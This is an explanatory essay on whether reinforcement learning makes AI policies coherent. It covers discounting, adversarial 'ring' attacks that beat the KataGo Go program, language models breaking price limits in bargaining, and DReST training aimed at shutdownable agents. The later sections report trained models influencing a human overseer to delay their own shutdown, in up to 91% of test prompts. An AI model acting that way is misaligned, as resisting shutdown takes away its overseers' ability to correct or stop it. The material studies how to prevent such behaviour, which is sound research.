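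Assigning credit to individual steps gets harder as trajectories get longer, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). An agent that takes fifty steps still gets only one reward. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) proposes using a separate model to estimate the probability that each step made progress, then adding this estimate to the step's credit. Agents trained this way reportedly learned faster and reached their goals in fewer steps. Despite the paper's title, the problem may not be solved. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still lists credit for individual turns as an open problem and calls one reward spread over the whole trajectory "the workhorse".

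More accurate credit assignment would speed up the removal of contradictions that hurt the outcome. It would not help remove harmless ones, since the correct estimate of a harmless step's contribution is zero.

### What makes waste costly

The best argument that training pushes policies broadly towards coherence is that almost any waste takes time. If taking longer reduces reward, a designer can penalise a particular cycle without foreseeing it.

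Discounting multiplies the final reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step taken. *IterResearch* (2025), which trains agents to do long research tasks, uses 0.995. At that rate, an agent that goes round a three-step loop before finishing loses about 1.5% of its reward, whatever the loop consists of. *IterResearch* lists circular reasoning, which revisits old hypotheses without new insight, as one behavior that discounting discourages. With discounting, trajectories became 5.7% shorter.

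Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the reward is right-or-wrong and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy takes the fewest steps on successful runs among the policies with the highest chance of success. A small fixed penalty per step has an equivalent effect. They trained two small models with and without a discount and tested them on grade-school maths problems. The discount made answers 22% shorter for one model and 13% shorter for the other, at almost the same accuracy. Accuracy held partly because they chose among discounts that hadn't lowered it in training.

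So a time penalty breaks ties that a right-or-wrong reward leaves, and it can remove loops that no one thought to test for. But it only penalises extra steps, and an inconsistent policy may not take any. A policy that picks A over B in one task, B over C in another and C over A in a third takes as many steps as a consistent policy.

A time penalty can also favour careless answers. Suppose a 100-token guess is right 80% of the time and a 500-token solution is right 95% of the time. The solution earns more with a discount of 0.9999 per token, but the guess earns more with 0.9995. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model trained with discounting can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they also penalise fast changes to the policy. Even a sensible length reward has this problem when the credit is noisy. Qian and colleagues found that shorter correct answers were likelier to be lucky,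 so a bonus for short correct answers partly rewards guessing. They instead give the bonus to answers that still score well when the model finishes them again.

A hard limit on steps or tokens is a cruder penalty because it discourages waste in a policy that needs nearly all of its allowance but not in one that finishes early.

Competition could, in principle, be a stronger pressure. An opponent rewarded for winning coins has an incentive to offer exactly the trades that the policy wrongly accepts. Offers that would appear by chance in 1 episode in 1,000 could then appear in most episodes, and the gradient would grow accordingly. This follows from the update rule, not from an experiment. The pressure would also apply only to trades that the game allows and the opponent discovers.

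### Conditions for removal

Outcome training removes an inconsistency only if several conditions hold at once. The expected gradient is a product, so it is zero or close to zero if any of the first three conditions fails.

- **The policy meets the situation in training.** The correction slows in proportion to how rarely the situation comes up, and a correction to an earlier choice can make it rarer still.
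- **The inconsistency lowers the return.** Fees, delays and contradictions that don't enter the reward don't count.
- **The policy sometimes chooses differently there.** If it never refuses a bad trade, training can't discover that refusing pays.
- **The loss stands out from other differences in return.** Suppose a contradictory step lowers the success rate from 51% to 50%. It takes roughly 20,000 attempts with the step and 20,000 without it before the gap is twice its standard error.
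- **Nothing outweighs the loss.** The inconsistency may save time or, like the wading bird's, earn more than a fixed ranking would. A penalty for leaving the reference policy can also protect it.

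## Whether consistency spreads beyond what training penalised

Each of the trader's three offers had its own logit, but in a neural network an update that makes the policy refuse one bad trade also changes how it responds to others. If these changes made the policy more consistent in general, training could remove inconsistencies that never came up in training. Otherwise, a trained policy would be consistent only about the choices that its training tasks tested.

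### Why a correction might spread

Suppose a policy computes the logit for accepting each trade by adding a number shared by all trades to a number specific to that trade. An update on a single trade moves both numbers equally, so that trade's logit moves twice as far as the logits of trades that training never offered. If the policy initially accepts every trade 90% of the time, then when its acceptance rate for the trained trade has fallen to 1%, its rate for the others has fallen to 23%.

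But refusal has spread here, which isn't the same as consistency. If the policy also used to take a free coin 90% of the time, it now takes one 23% of the time. Training tasks with good offers would push the shared number back up. To do well on both kinds of offer, a network would then need to use a feature that distinguishes them, such as whether an offer costs more than it brings in. A network that used this feature would refuse bad trades it had never seen and accept good ones. So a wider variety of tasks covers more situations directly and leaves fewer simple rules that fit them all.

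Another argument for spread is that consistent preferences can be simpler to represent. A policy with a separate rule for every pair of 100 items needs 4,950 rules. A policy that gives each item a score needs only 100 numbers, and scores can't produce a cycle. If the network uses scores, training on the 99 pairs of neighbours in the ranking also determines the other 4,851 choices. The difference is larger for tasks with many steps. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row allow 1,024 paths, and a planner can handle them all with one procedure that predicts where each path leads and compares the results. A network with a limited number of weights, trained on thousands of tasks, might therefore earn more reward with a general planner than with many special rules. If the planner compared outcomes by a single standard, its choices would be consistent in unfamiliar situations too.

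This argument supports generality better than consistency. Picking the option that wins on the most attributes is also a compact rule that works for any number of items, yet its preferences can cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. A general planner could also rank outcomes by whatever goal the prompt contained, and so plan well without a fixed ranking of its own.

### What competence at many goals requires

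The predictive half of such a planner is a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action in each state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model in this sense, whether or not its designers built one in.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal together with the history so far and picks an action. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of items in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times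 the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent handles goals of depth 51 as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the bound rises to 0.14. At depth 5,001, with the same relative success rate, the bound falls to 0.014. An agent that handles long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

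In the proof, the agent is given goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and an observer sees which one it chooses. For example, suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent will push it ten times, and with its first action it must commit to the door opening either more than six times or at most six times. A competent agent commits to "more than six", which has a 65% chance. When the threshold is seven, it commits to "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, without asking the agent for a probability.

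The policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any information about the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal about the next state and is the same whatever those probabilities are.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

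The theorem supports the idea that knowledge spreads across tasks. The proof uses only n simple goals, so an agent that learns to achieve a small set of goals may already have the knowledge it would need for very different ones. However, the theorem assumes the agent is already competent, so it doesn't show that training on some goals produces competence at others. It shows that the policy encodes a model, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with it.

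Competence at achieving given goals doesn't determine which outcomes an agent prefers, because the goal is an input. Suppose an agent can reach any of A, B and C for certain. Given the goal "A or B" it goes to A, given "B or C" it goes to B, and given "C or A" it goes to C. It achieves every goal, so its failure rate is zero, yet its choices form a cycle. An agent that always chose the alphabetically first option would be equally competent, and an observer would recover the same world model from both. A competent agent has to choose an alternative that is much more likely to succeed than the others, but it can choose in any pattern among alternatives that serve the goal about equally well.

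Richens and colleagues contrast their result with theorems like Savage's, which start from an agent with consistent preferences and derive the beliefs and utilities that would explain its choices. Their own result assumes competence instead, and they point out that current systems don't satisfy the axioms of rationality.

### Why local rules might remain

The case against consistency spreading starts from what a reward does inside a network. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that it shouldn't be treated as a measure of how good an outcome is. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, for example, they strengthen computations such as those for recognising trash, going towards it and putting it away. In Turner's words, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an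 agent". He concludes that a trained agent won't, for the most part, come to value reward itself, and that a reward function isn't best understood as a utility function.

On this view, a trained policy is a set of rules that happened to earn reward, and training resolves a conflict between two rules only where the conflict lowers reward. Suppose a cleaning robot learns to clear paper before cans in offices, cans before bottles in kitchens, and bottles before paper in parks. It has time to clear everything at every site, so it always earns the full reward and training never changes these orders. If the robot is then moved to a new building where it has time to clear only one of two objects, and its rules respond to the objects and not to the site, its choices will form a cycle, with paper chosen over cans, cans over bottles, and bottles over paper.

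Turner's argument is a good reason not to infer that a policy maximises reward merely because developers trained it on reward, but it doesn't settle how widely the policy's consistency will extend. Training on reward strengthens any computation that leads to reward, including a general planner if one develops. Whether one develops depends on the network's capacity and the training tasks, so the argument from economy is relevant again.

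Some early experiments showed that a learned rule can carry over to new situations without the developers' purpose, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The best-known case is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun, where it earned its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go to the end.

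The CoinRun agent, however, behaved fairly consistently, getting past obstacles in new levels and heading for the same place each time, so it isn't an example of a patchwork. Training can therefore produce a stable disposition that extends well beyond the training levels but isn't the one the reward was for. An inconsistency could extend in the same way if a rule that produces it earned full reward in training.

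### Exploits in superhuman Go programs

Go programs offer a harder test of whether consistency spreads, because their training penalises exploitation directly. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The network learned by self-play, in which the program played against itself and training adjusted the network to imitate the moves that the search picked and to predict who won. Self-play should remove any weakness that a copy of the program can find, because the weakness loses games. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

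In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of the strongest KataGo network and trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It started from random weights and trained against earlier versions of KataGo, from weaker to stronger.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

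They next trained an attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. With search, KataGo examines many positions, called visits, before each move. At 4,096 visits, where the unpatched KataGo is much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

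This attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the same amateur can beat the attacker. This cycle in who wins doesn't show that any of the players has cyclic preferences. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, until the estimate collapsed, often one move before the capture. KataGo's training gave it one aim, to win, and it lost because it misjudged positions.

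The result still matters for the coherence argument that capable systems should stop being exploitable. KataGo had trained against an opponent of its own strength for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and it still had a weakness that people could learn to use. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time. The attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

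KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the corrected networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested longer training of this sort and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's kind of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence.

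| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with newer attacks added to training | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
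| Same program | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and in the nine-round experiment the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defence. But each correction protected against little beyond the attacks it came from. After a few rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker, then lost to a ring with a different shape or a different group of stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against.

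Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they considered it a favourable case. The rules are fixed, each turn allows few moves, and the programs play far better than any human. They suspect that self-play leaves the programs weak in unusual positions, because an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way gives a program little reason to explore them. A language model might generalise a correction further than KataGo does, since it can take in a warning stated in words, as a novice Go player can, but experiments on Go programs can't test that.

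Later work hasn't overturned these results. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the 97% win rate, and finds weak spots with less computation by searching for situations that a trained agent handles badly instead of training an attacker. In adversarial training on games where both players can gain, an attacker can reduce its victim's score to zero by wrecking the game for both, which teaches the victim nothing useful. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a method that keeps attackers from sabotaging themselves. In a small coin-collecting game, policies trained this way held up better against new attacks. This suggests that the choice of opponents affects how far corrections spread, though the paper's games are much simpler than Go.

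### Keeping to a price limit

Bargaining is closer to the trades in the money pump, and developers can train language models on it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate the price of goods like those on Craigslist. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and neither knows the other's limit. They exchange messages and formal offers for up to ten rounds, and either can walk away.

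A negotiator is individually rational if it never agrees to a price beyond its own limit. The clearest test is a negotiation in which the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so any deal is a loss for at least one side and the right outcome is no deal. Bergemann and colleagues ran 400 such negotiations in each condition and counted how often a model agreed to a price beyond its limit.

They trained two versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The training began with supervised learning, in which the models imitated transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, against GPT-4.1. These are the violation rates of the smaller model as a seller:

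| Opponent | Before training | After supervised learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| o3-mini, absent from training | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

The second row corresponds to 16 violations, then 1, then 26. The jump from 1 to 26 is too large to be chance. The difference between 16 and 26 is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that reinforcement learning left the model with more violations than it started with.

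Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward, which has four parts. Two reward well-formed commands. The third rewards consistent bargaining, and the model loses credit if it accepts a deal worse than one it has already rejected, or proposes terms worse than those the opponent has already rejected. The fourth is the model's share of the available gains if it makes a deal within its limit, and 0 otherwise. So when no profitable deal exists, walking away and selling at a loss earn the same, and GRPO doesn't push the model towards either. A profitable deal exists in about 65% of the sampled scenarios, and in those, closing a deal usually earns more than walking away. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a bias towards closing deals.

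The model's behaviour did spread from negotiations where closing a deal makes money to those where it loses money, as refusal did through the shared number in the earlier example. Supervised learning had taught the models to hold out for good terms. When the smaller model was the buyer against GPT-4.1, its share of the gains rose from 22% to 41% after supervised learning, then fell to 20% after reinforcement learning.

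The consistency part of the reward resembles Thornley's rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. A model can satisfy it and still sell below its limit, as long as it hasn't rejected a better price earlier. Rewarding one kind of consistency didn't produce another, although the pull towards closing deals means this wasn't a clean test.

The larger model's violation rate as a seller never rose above 0.25%, even though its reward didn't penalise loss-making deals either. Training also pushed it towards closing deals, as it had the smaller model. As a seller against GPT-4.1, it closed 97% of profitable negotiations before training, 49% after supervised learning and 99% after reinforcement learning. Its low violation rate fits the view that more capable models keep to a rule even where the reward doesn't enforce it. But Bergemann and colleagues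 compared only two models, which also differed in their training settings, so they can't say whether size was the reason.

The violation rate also depends on the opponent. GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025 without this training, violated its limit as a seller in 11.5% of the unprofitable negotiations when the buyer was OpenAI's o3, compared with an average of 2.3% over all buyers. A model that keeps to its limit against one opponent may violate it against a more persistent one, so a low violation rate in training is only weak evidence of how the model will behave with other opponents.

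All of this measures how well a model sticks to an instruction under pressure. The prompt supplies both the limit and the formula for profit. A model that sells too cheaply may have lost track of a number or given more weight to agreeing with the other party. Finding out whether it prefers a sale to a profit would require testing it across many prices and opponents to see whether a single trade-off explains its choices.

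### From economics questions to games

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in these experiments that training can spread useful reasoning. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, they tested whether training on written economics problems would improve a model's play in games against other agents. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned step by step and trained it to imitate 868 correct worked solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on 1,800 questions about game theory, decision biases and logic, rewarding the format and correctness of its answers. The model never played a game during training. On 300 new questions, it answered 145 correctly before training, 179 after imitation and 186 after GRPO.

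Zhou and colleagues then had the model play ten games against itself, 20 times each, and recorded how often the result was a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own move. The rate was 59% at the start, 63% after imitation and 69% after reinforcement learning. The model also played ten other games against GPT-4o-mini, with ten rounds of each. Its average win rate rose from 49% at the start to 53% after imitation and 56% after reinforcement learning.

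They interpret this as an "equilibrium prior", a general tendency towards moves that are best replies to each other. They suggest that because the reward depends on the final answer, the model learns to plan backwards from the end and to reject moves that some other move always beats.

The gain in self-play is probably real but uneven, with two of the ten games accounting for almost three quarters of it. The equilibrium rate rose from 25% to 65% in one of those two, the Wait-Go game, but fell from 65% to 50% in Trigame. The improvement against GPT-4o-mini is seven games in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The model also lost every round of Nim, a game with a simple arithmetical solution, at every stage of training.

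The skill also didn't have to generalise very far, because some of the training questions asked for the equilibrium of a small payoff table, and a game adds the step of acting on the answer. It still transferred from written problems to play, which supports the claim that a general procedure can serve many tasks. Together with the bargaining results, this suggests that reinforcement learning spreads whatever behaviour is rewarded, which was correct reasoning in one case and closing deals in the other.

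Equilibrium play shows that the trained model can work out how to play for the payoffs it is given. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, it reached the equilibrium in all 20 rounds. But a model could learn to solve every such game and still prefer one holiday to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, because its training never required it to put its own values on the holidays.

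## Rewards that train a policy to lack certain preferences

Training on outcomes does not always push a policy towards complete preferences. One group of researchers has written a reward that reliably leaves gaps in a policy's preferences, and has trained small agents and language models on it. An agent that prefers longer runs to shorter ones has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and the researchers want to train agents that lack that reason.

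### Preferences only within a length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the time until the agent is shut down. Such an agent may prefer a long run with 2 coins to a long run with 1 coin, but it has no preference between either and a short run with 1 coin. As with the agent that couldn't rank anchovy pizza, no utility function can represent its preferences. It can still avoid the money pump for completeness by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down.

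*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Random choice alone doesn't prove a preferential gap, because an exactly indifferent agent may also choose at random. The choice must also stay random when one option improves slightly, as with the extra cent.

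A policy with a weak preference and noisy choices would also keep choosing at random, but it would choose an option more often as that option improved. The optimal policy under a penalty for moving away from a reference policy behaves this way. An experimenter therefore has to check both whether the choice stays random and whether the odds change as the option improves.

POST concerns choices between definite trajectories, but outside a laboratory an agent can rarely be sure when a run will end, and resisting shutdown only makes a late ending more likely. Thornley and his co-authors therefore need a further premise, that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give up anything to shift probability between them. For example, someone who doesn't care which flavour of ice cream a wheel picks won't pay the shop a dollar to bias the wheel. They argue that training would teach a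 capable agent to follow this rule, because an agent that broke it would be giving something up for a shift in probability that it could have made without any sacrifice when it chose at random.

From POST and several such conditions, Thornley derives a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as a sum: for each length, take the option's expected utility given that length, and add these up. One of their test prompts shows the difference. An agent can leave its human overseer alone or influence when the overseer shuts it down:

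| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected coins | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 90% chance, 21 coins | 10% chance, 46 coins | 23.5 | 67 |
| Influence the overseer | 25% chance, 8 coins | 75% chance, 30 coins | 24.5 | 38 |

An agent that maximises expected coins influences the overseer. An agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't, because influence brings fewer coins at either length.

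### A reward that discounts repetition

The training reward is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same task many times in a series, without being able to tell which run of the series it is in. Collecting a coin earns

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose.
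- N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had this length.
- i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of lengths available.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

Each repetition of a length multiplies its later rewards by λ. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its runs evenly. The agent receives the full reward for a length it has chosen exactly that many times, a smaller reward for one it has chosen more often, and a larger reward for one it has chosen less often.

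In an example from Cullen and colleagues, a run lasts two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing a button adds a step, enough to reach a coin worth 4. Dividing each coin's value by m makes the best coin at either length worth 1. With λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the best coin earns 1 in the first run of a series. In the second run, it earns 0.95 if the length is the same as in the first and 1.05 if it is different. Over two runs, such an agent earns 1.95 if it always presses the button, and 2.00 on average if it presses at random half the time.

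The difference grows with the length of the series. If the agent presses the button with probability p, each earlier run multiplies the reward for a long run by 0.9 with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. These are the resulting averages for a series of 32 runs:

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always presses the button | 15.9 |
| Presses it 90% of the time | 22.9 |
| Presses it 70% of the time | 30.6 |
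| Presses it half the time | 32.7 |
| Does 16 short runs, then 16 long ones | 36.9 |

The last behaviour earns the most, but it requires knowing how far the series has gone, so the agent must not be able to tell its runs apart. Without that information, it does best by randomising between the lengths. Within a length it should never randomise, because an agent that presses the button and then takes the coin worth 2 earns only half the reward available in that run.

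Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for any series of more than one run, the policy with the highest expected return is maximally neutral between lengths and maximally useful within them. The claim about neutrality appears to fail for long series. With 64 runs and λ = 0.9, the settings in their experiment, the same arithmetic gives an expected return of 66.9 for an even split and 67.6 for a 70–30 split. A length that the agent rarely chooses builds up a large multiplier by the end of the series, and the occasional run that collects it more than makes up for the lower reward in the other runs. The gap is small at these settings and disappears in shorter series.

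### Agents in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in gridworlds, small mazes where an agent moves one square per step. They gave the agent separate parameters for each situation and trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. They measured the agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, which is 1 if it splits evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

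In the main gridworld, runs lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Ten agents trained on an ordinary reward, the value of the coins, ended with an average neutrality of 0.20 and a usefulness of 0.94. Ten agents trained on DReST ended at 0.99 and 0.90. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and collected the best coin they could reach either way. They settled near an even split even though a 70–30 split would have earned slightly more. This makes sense if the update credited each run only with its own reward, because the more common length then earns less on average, and each update pushes the agent back towards an even split.

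The divisor m is a weak point because nobody knows the most an agent could achieve in a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore dropped it and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to roughly an 89–11 split, as long as the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. So a rough estimate of m may be enough.

Cullen and colleagues then trained each neural network on many gridworlds. They used two standard methods, PPO and A2C, which both train a second network to predict returns. The training set had 976 gridworlds, many of them rotated, reflected or shifted copies of one another. The 200 test gridworlds came from designs the agents had not seen. Each result is an average over five training runs.

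| Method and reward | Usefulness in training | Usefulness on the test set | Neutrality on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues report that the DReST agents were 11% more useful than the ordinary agents on the test set with PPO and 18% more useful with A2C (17% if calculated from the rounded scores). They suggest that random choice kept the agents from memorising the training gridworlds. Another possibility is that short runs are easier to complete well in an unfamiliar maze, and only the DReST agents often chose them. The usefulness measure also ignores the coins an agent gives up by choosing a short run.

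A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79–21 if it is the same in every gridworld, so the agents were less neutral in new mazes than in the single maze of the earlier study. Their neutrality depended on the variety of the training tasks. After 20 million steps with PPO, neutrality on the test set was 0.52 for agents trained on 34 gridworlds, 0.70 with rotated and reflected copies added, and 0.81 with shifted copies as well. As with the corrections to Go programs, how far the lack of a preference generalizes depends on the training, but here simple copies of the same few designs improved generalization considerably.

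### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on 400 prompts that described such choices in words. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that draws several answers to a prompt and scores each by its reward minus the average reward of the others. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coins, the model trained on an ordinary reward chose the best long run every time. The DReST model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times.

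They then gave both models 100 prompts like the one about the overseer. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. The 47% rate is weak evidence for Neutrality+, which requires a rate of zero. A model that had learned to pick at random between two options would have influenced the overseer about 50% of the time.

A later experiment deals with this problem. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a 2026 forum post with the same title, Thornley, carissacullen and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with RLOO. The 2,048 training prompts covered 40 kinds of task, and the test prompts covered other kinds. Each training prompt offered the best and worst run of each length. A further 500 prompts offered a choice that was absent from training, which was to accept a lower score at each length in exchange for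 a later shutdown. Accepting always raised the expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on new tasks | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Prompts where paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

A general drift towards random answers would have moved both models' probability of paying towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's fell past 0.5, and Llama's, which began below 0.5, fell further. On three sets of control prompts, Qwen tended to influence shutdown when doing so was better at each length, was close to even when it was neither better nor worse, and tended not to when it was worse. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at each length. It may have learned something closer to a rule of leaving shutdown alone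 than to Neutrality+, and such a rule would be a preference rather than the lack of one.

The comparison is also between trained and untrained models, so it doesn't show how models of this size would behave after the same amount of training on an ordinary reward.

### Whether the gap is real

A sceptic can say that DReST never produces a gap. The total reward for a series is an ordinary return, so a policy that maximises its average is maximising expected utility over series, with higher utility for more varied series. The randomness is then like the wading bird's cycle, a pattern in the single choices of an agent that ranks longer stretches coherently. If such an agent could count its runs, it would make every choice without randomising, as in the 16 short runs followed by 16 long ones.

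That describes the reward correctly, but the trained network needn't represent the series or value variety across it. After training there is no multiplier, and the network just has a habit of choosing randomly between lengths and consistently among options of the same length. On the behavioural definition, this is a preferential gap if the odds don't change when one option improves. On the mentalist view, where a preference is a judgement that explains the choice, the experiments don't settle whether it is a gap, since none of them examined the inside of the networks.

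The evidence on improved options is mostly indirect. In the gridworld study, agents consistently chose a long run with 2 coins over a long run with 1, and chose at random between a short run with 1 coin and either of the long ones. But each gridworld had its own agent, so no single agent showed all three choices. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge this and expect one agent trained on several gridworlds to behave the same way. The small Llama model provides more direct evidence. Its long run was worth between 1 and 25 coins more than its short one, depending on the prompt, and its neutrality averaged 0.966 per prompt, which is too high for a model that took the long run whenever the difference was large.

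Part of this insensitivity comes from dividing by m. If the long run's best coin is worth 5 instead of 4, m rises too, and taking that coin still earns 1. The reward for a coin therefore depends on which other coins the agent could have reached. An observer who counts those other coins as part of the outcome can again find a utility function that fits, but it doesn't help predict a choice between a short run and a slightly better long one.

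The experiments show something narrower, that outcome training can leave preferences incomplete when someone designs the reward for that purpose. In the same gridworlds, the ordinary reward taught the agents a firm preference for one run length wherever a longer run earned more.

### Later training on ordinary rewards

Neither the gridworld study nor the 2026 experiments continued training DReST-trained agents with an ordinary reward. The update rule suggests that the gap wouldn't last. For a choice between two options, the expected gradient on the logit is p(1 − p) times the difference in return, where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 250 times as large as at p = 0.999, so training changes an even split much faster than a near-certain choice.

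The first gridworld study supports this. Its agents trained on ordinary rewards began by moving in every direction with equal probability and ended up pressing the button almost every time. A penalty for leaving the reference policy would slow the change without stopping it. If the reference policy takes the long run half the time, the long run earns 0.5 more, and the penalty's weight β is 0.5, the best policy under the penalty takes the long run 73% of the time.

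The gap would remain where later tasks don't reward one length over another, or in situations that later training doesn't cover. Developers could also keep the discount throughout training, since Thornley and colleagues point out that it can multiply any reward function. Developers would then have to repeat each task many times (32 times per series in the 2026 experiments) and ensure that the agent can't tell the repetitions apart, which may be difficult if the agent keeps notes or changes files on a real computer.

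### What neutrality costs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that the training, even when it works, makes an agent give up too much. Suppose a run lasts two steps and a button adds three, enough to collect another coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares its reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion, that you'll be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument leaves out how paying affects the chance of jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run.

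The loss in coins has no limit, as Thorstad says, but with two lengths and an even split, the agent always averages at least half of what the better length offers. If the short run is worth 2 coins and the long one 100, it averages 51. Thornley answers that a deployed agent will seldom face such a clean choice, and that an agent following Neutrality+ would work as hard as one that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. In the overseer prompt, the agent gives up 1 coin out of 24.5 by leaving the overseer alone. Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one, and they leave testing everyday usefulness to later work. Nobody has yet run such a test on long tasks, where finishing may require more time, so the size of the loss is unknown.

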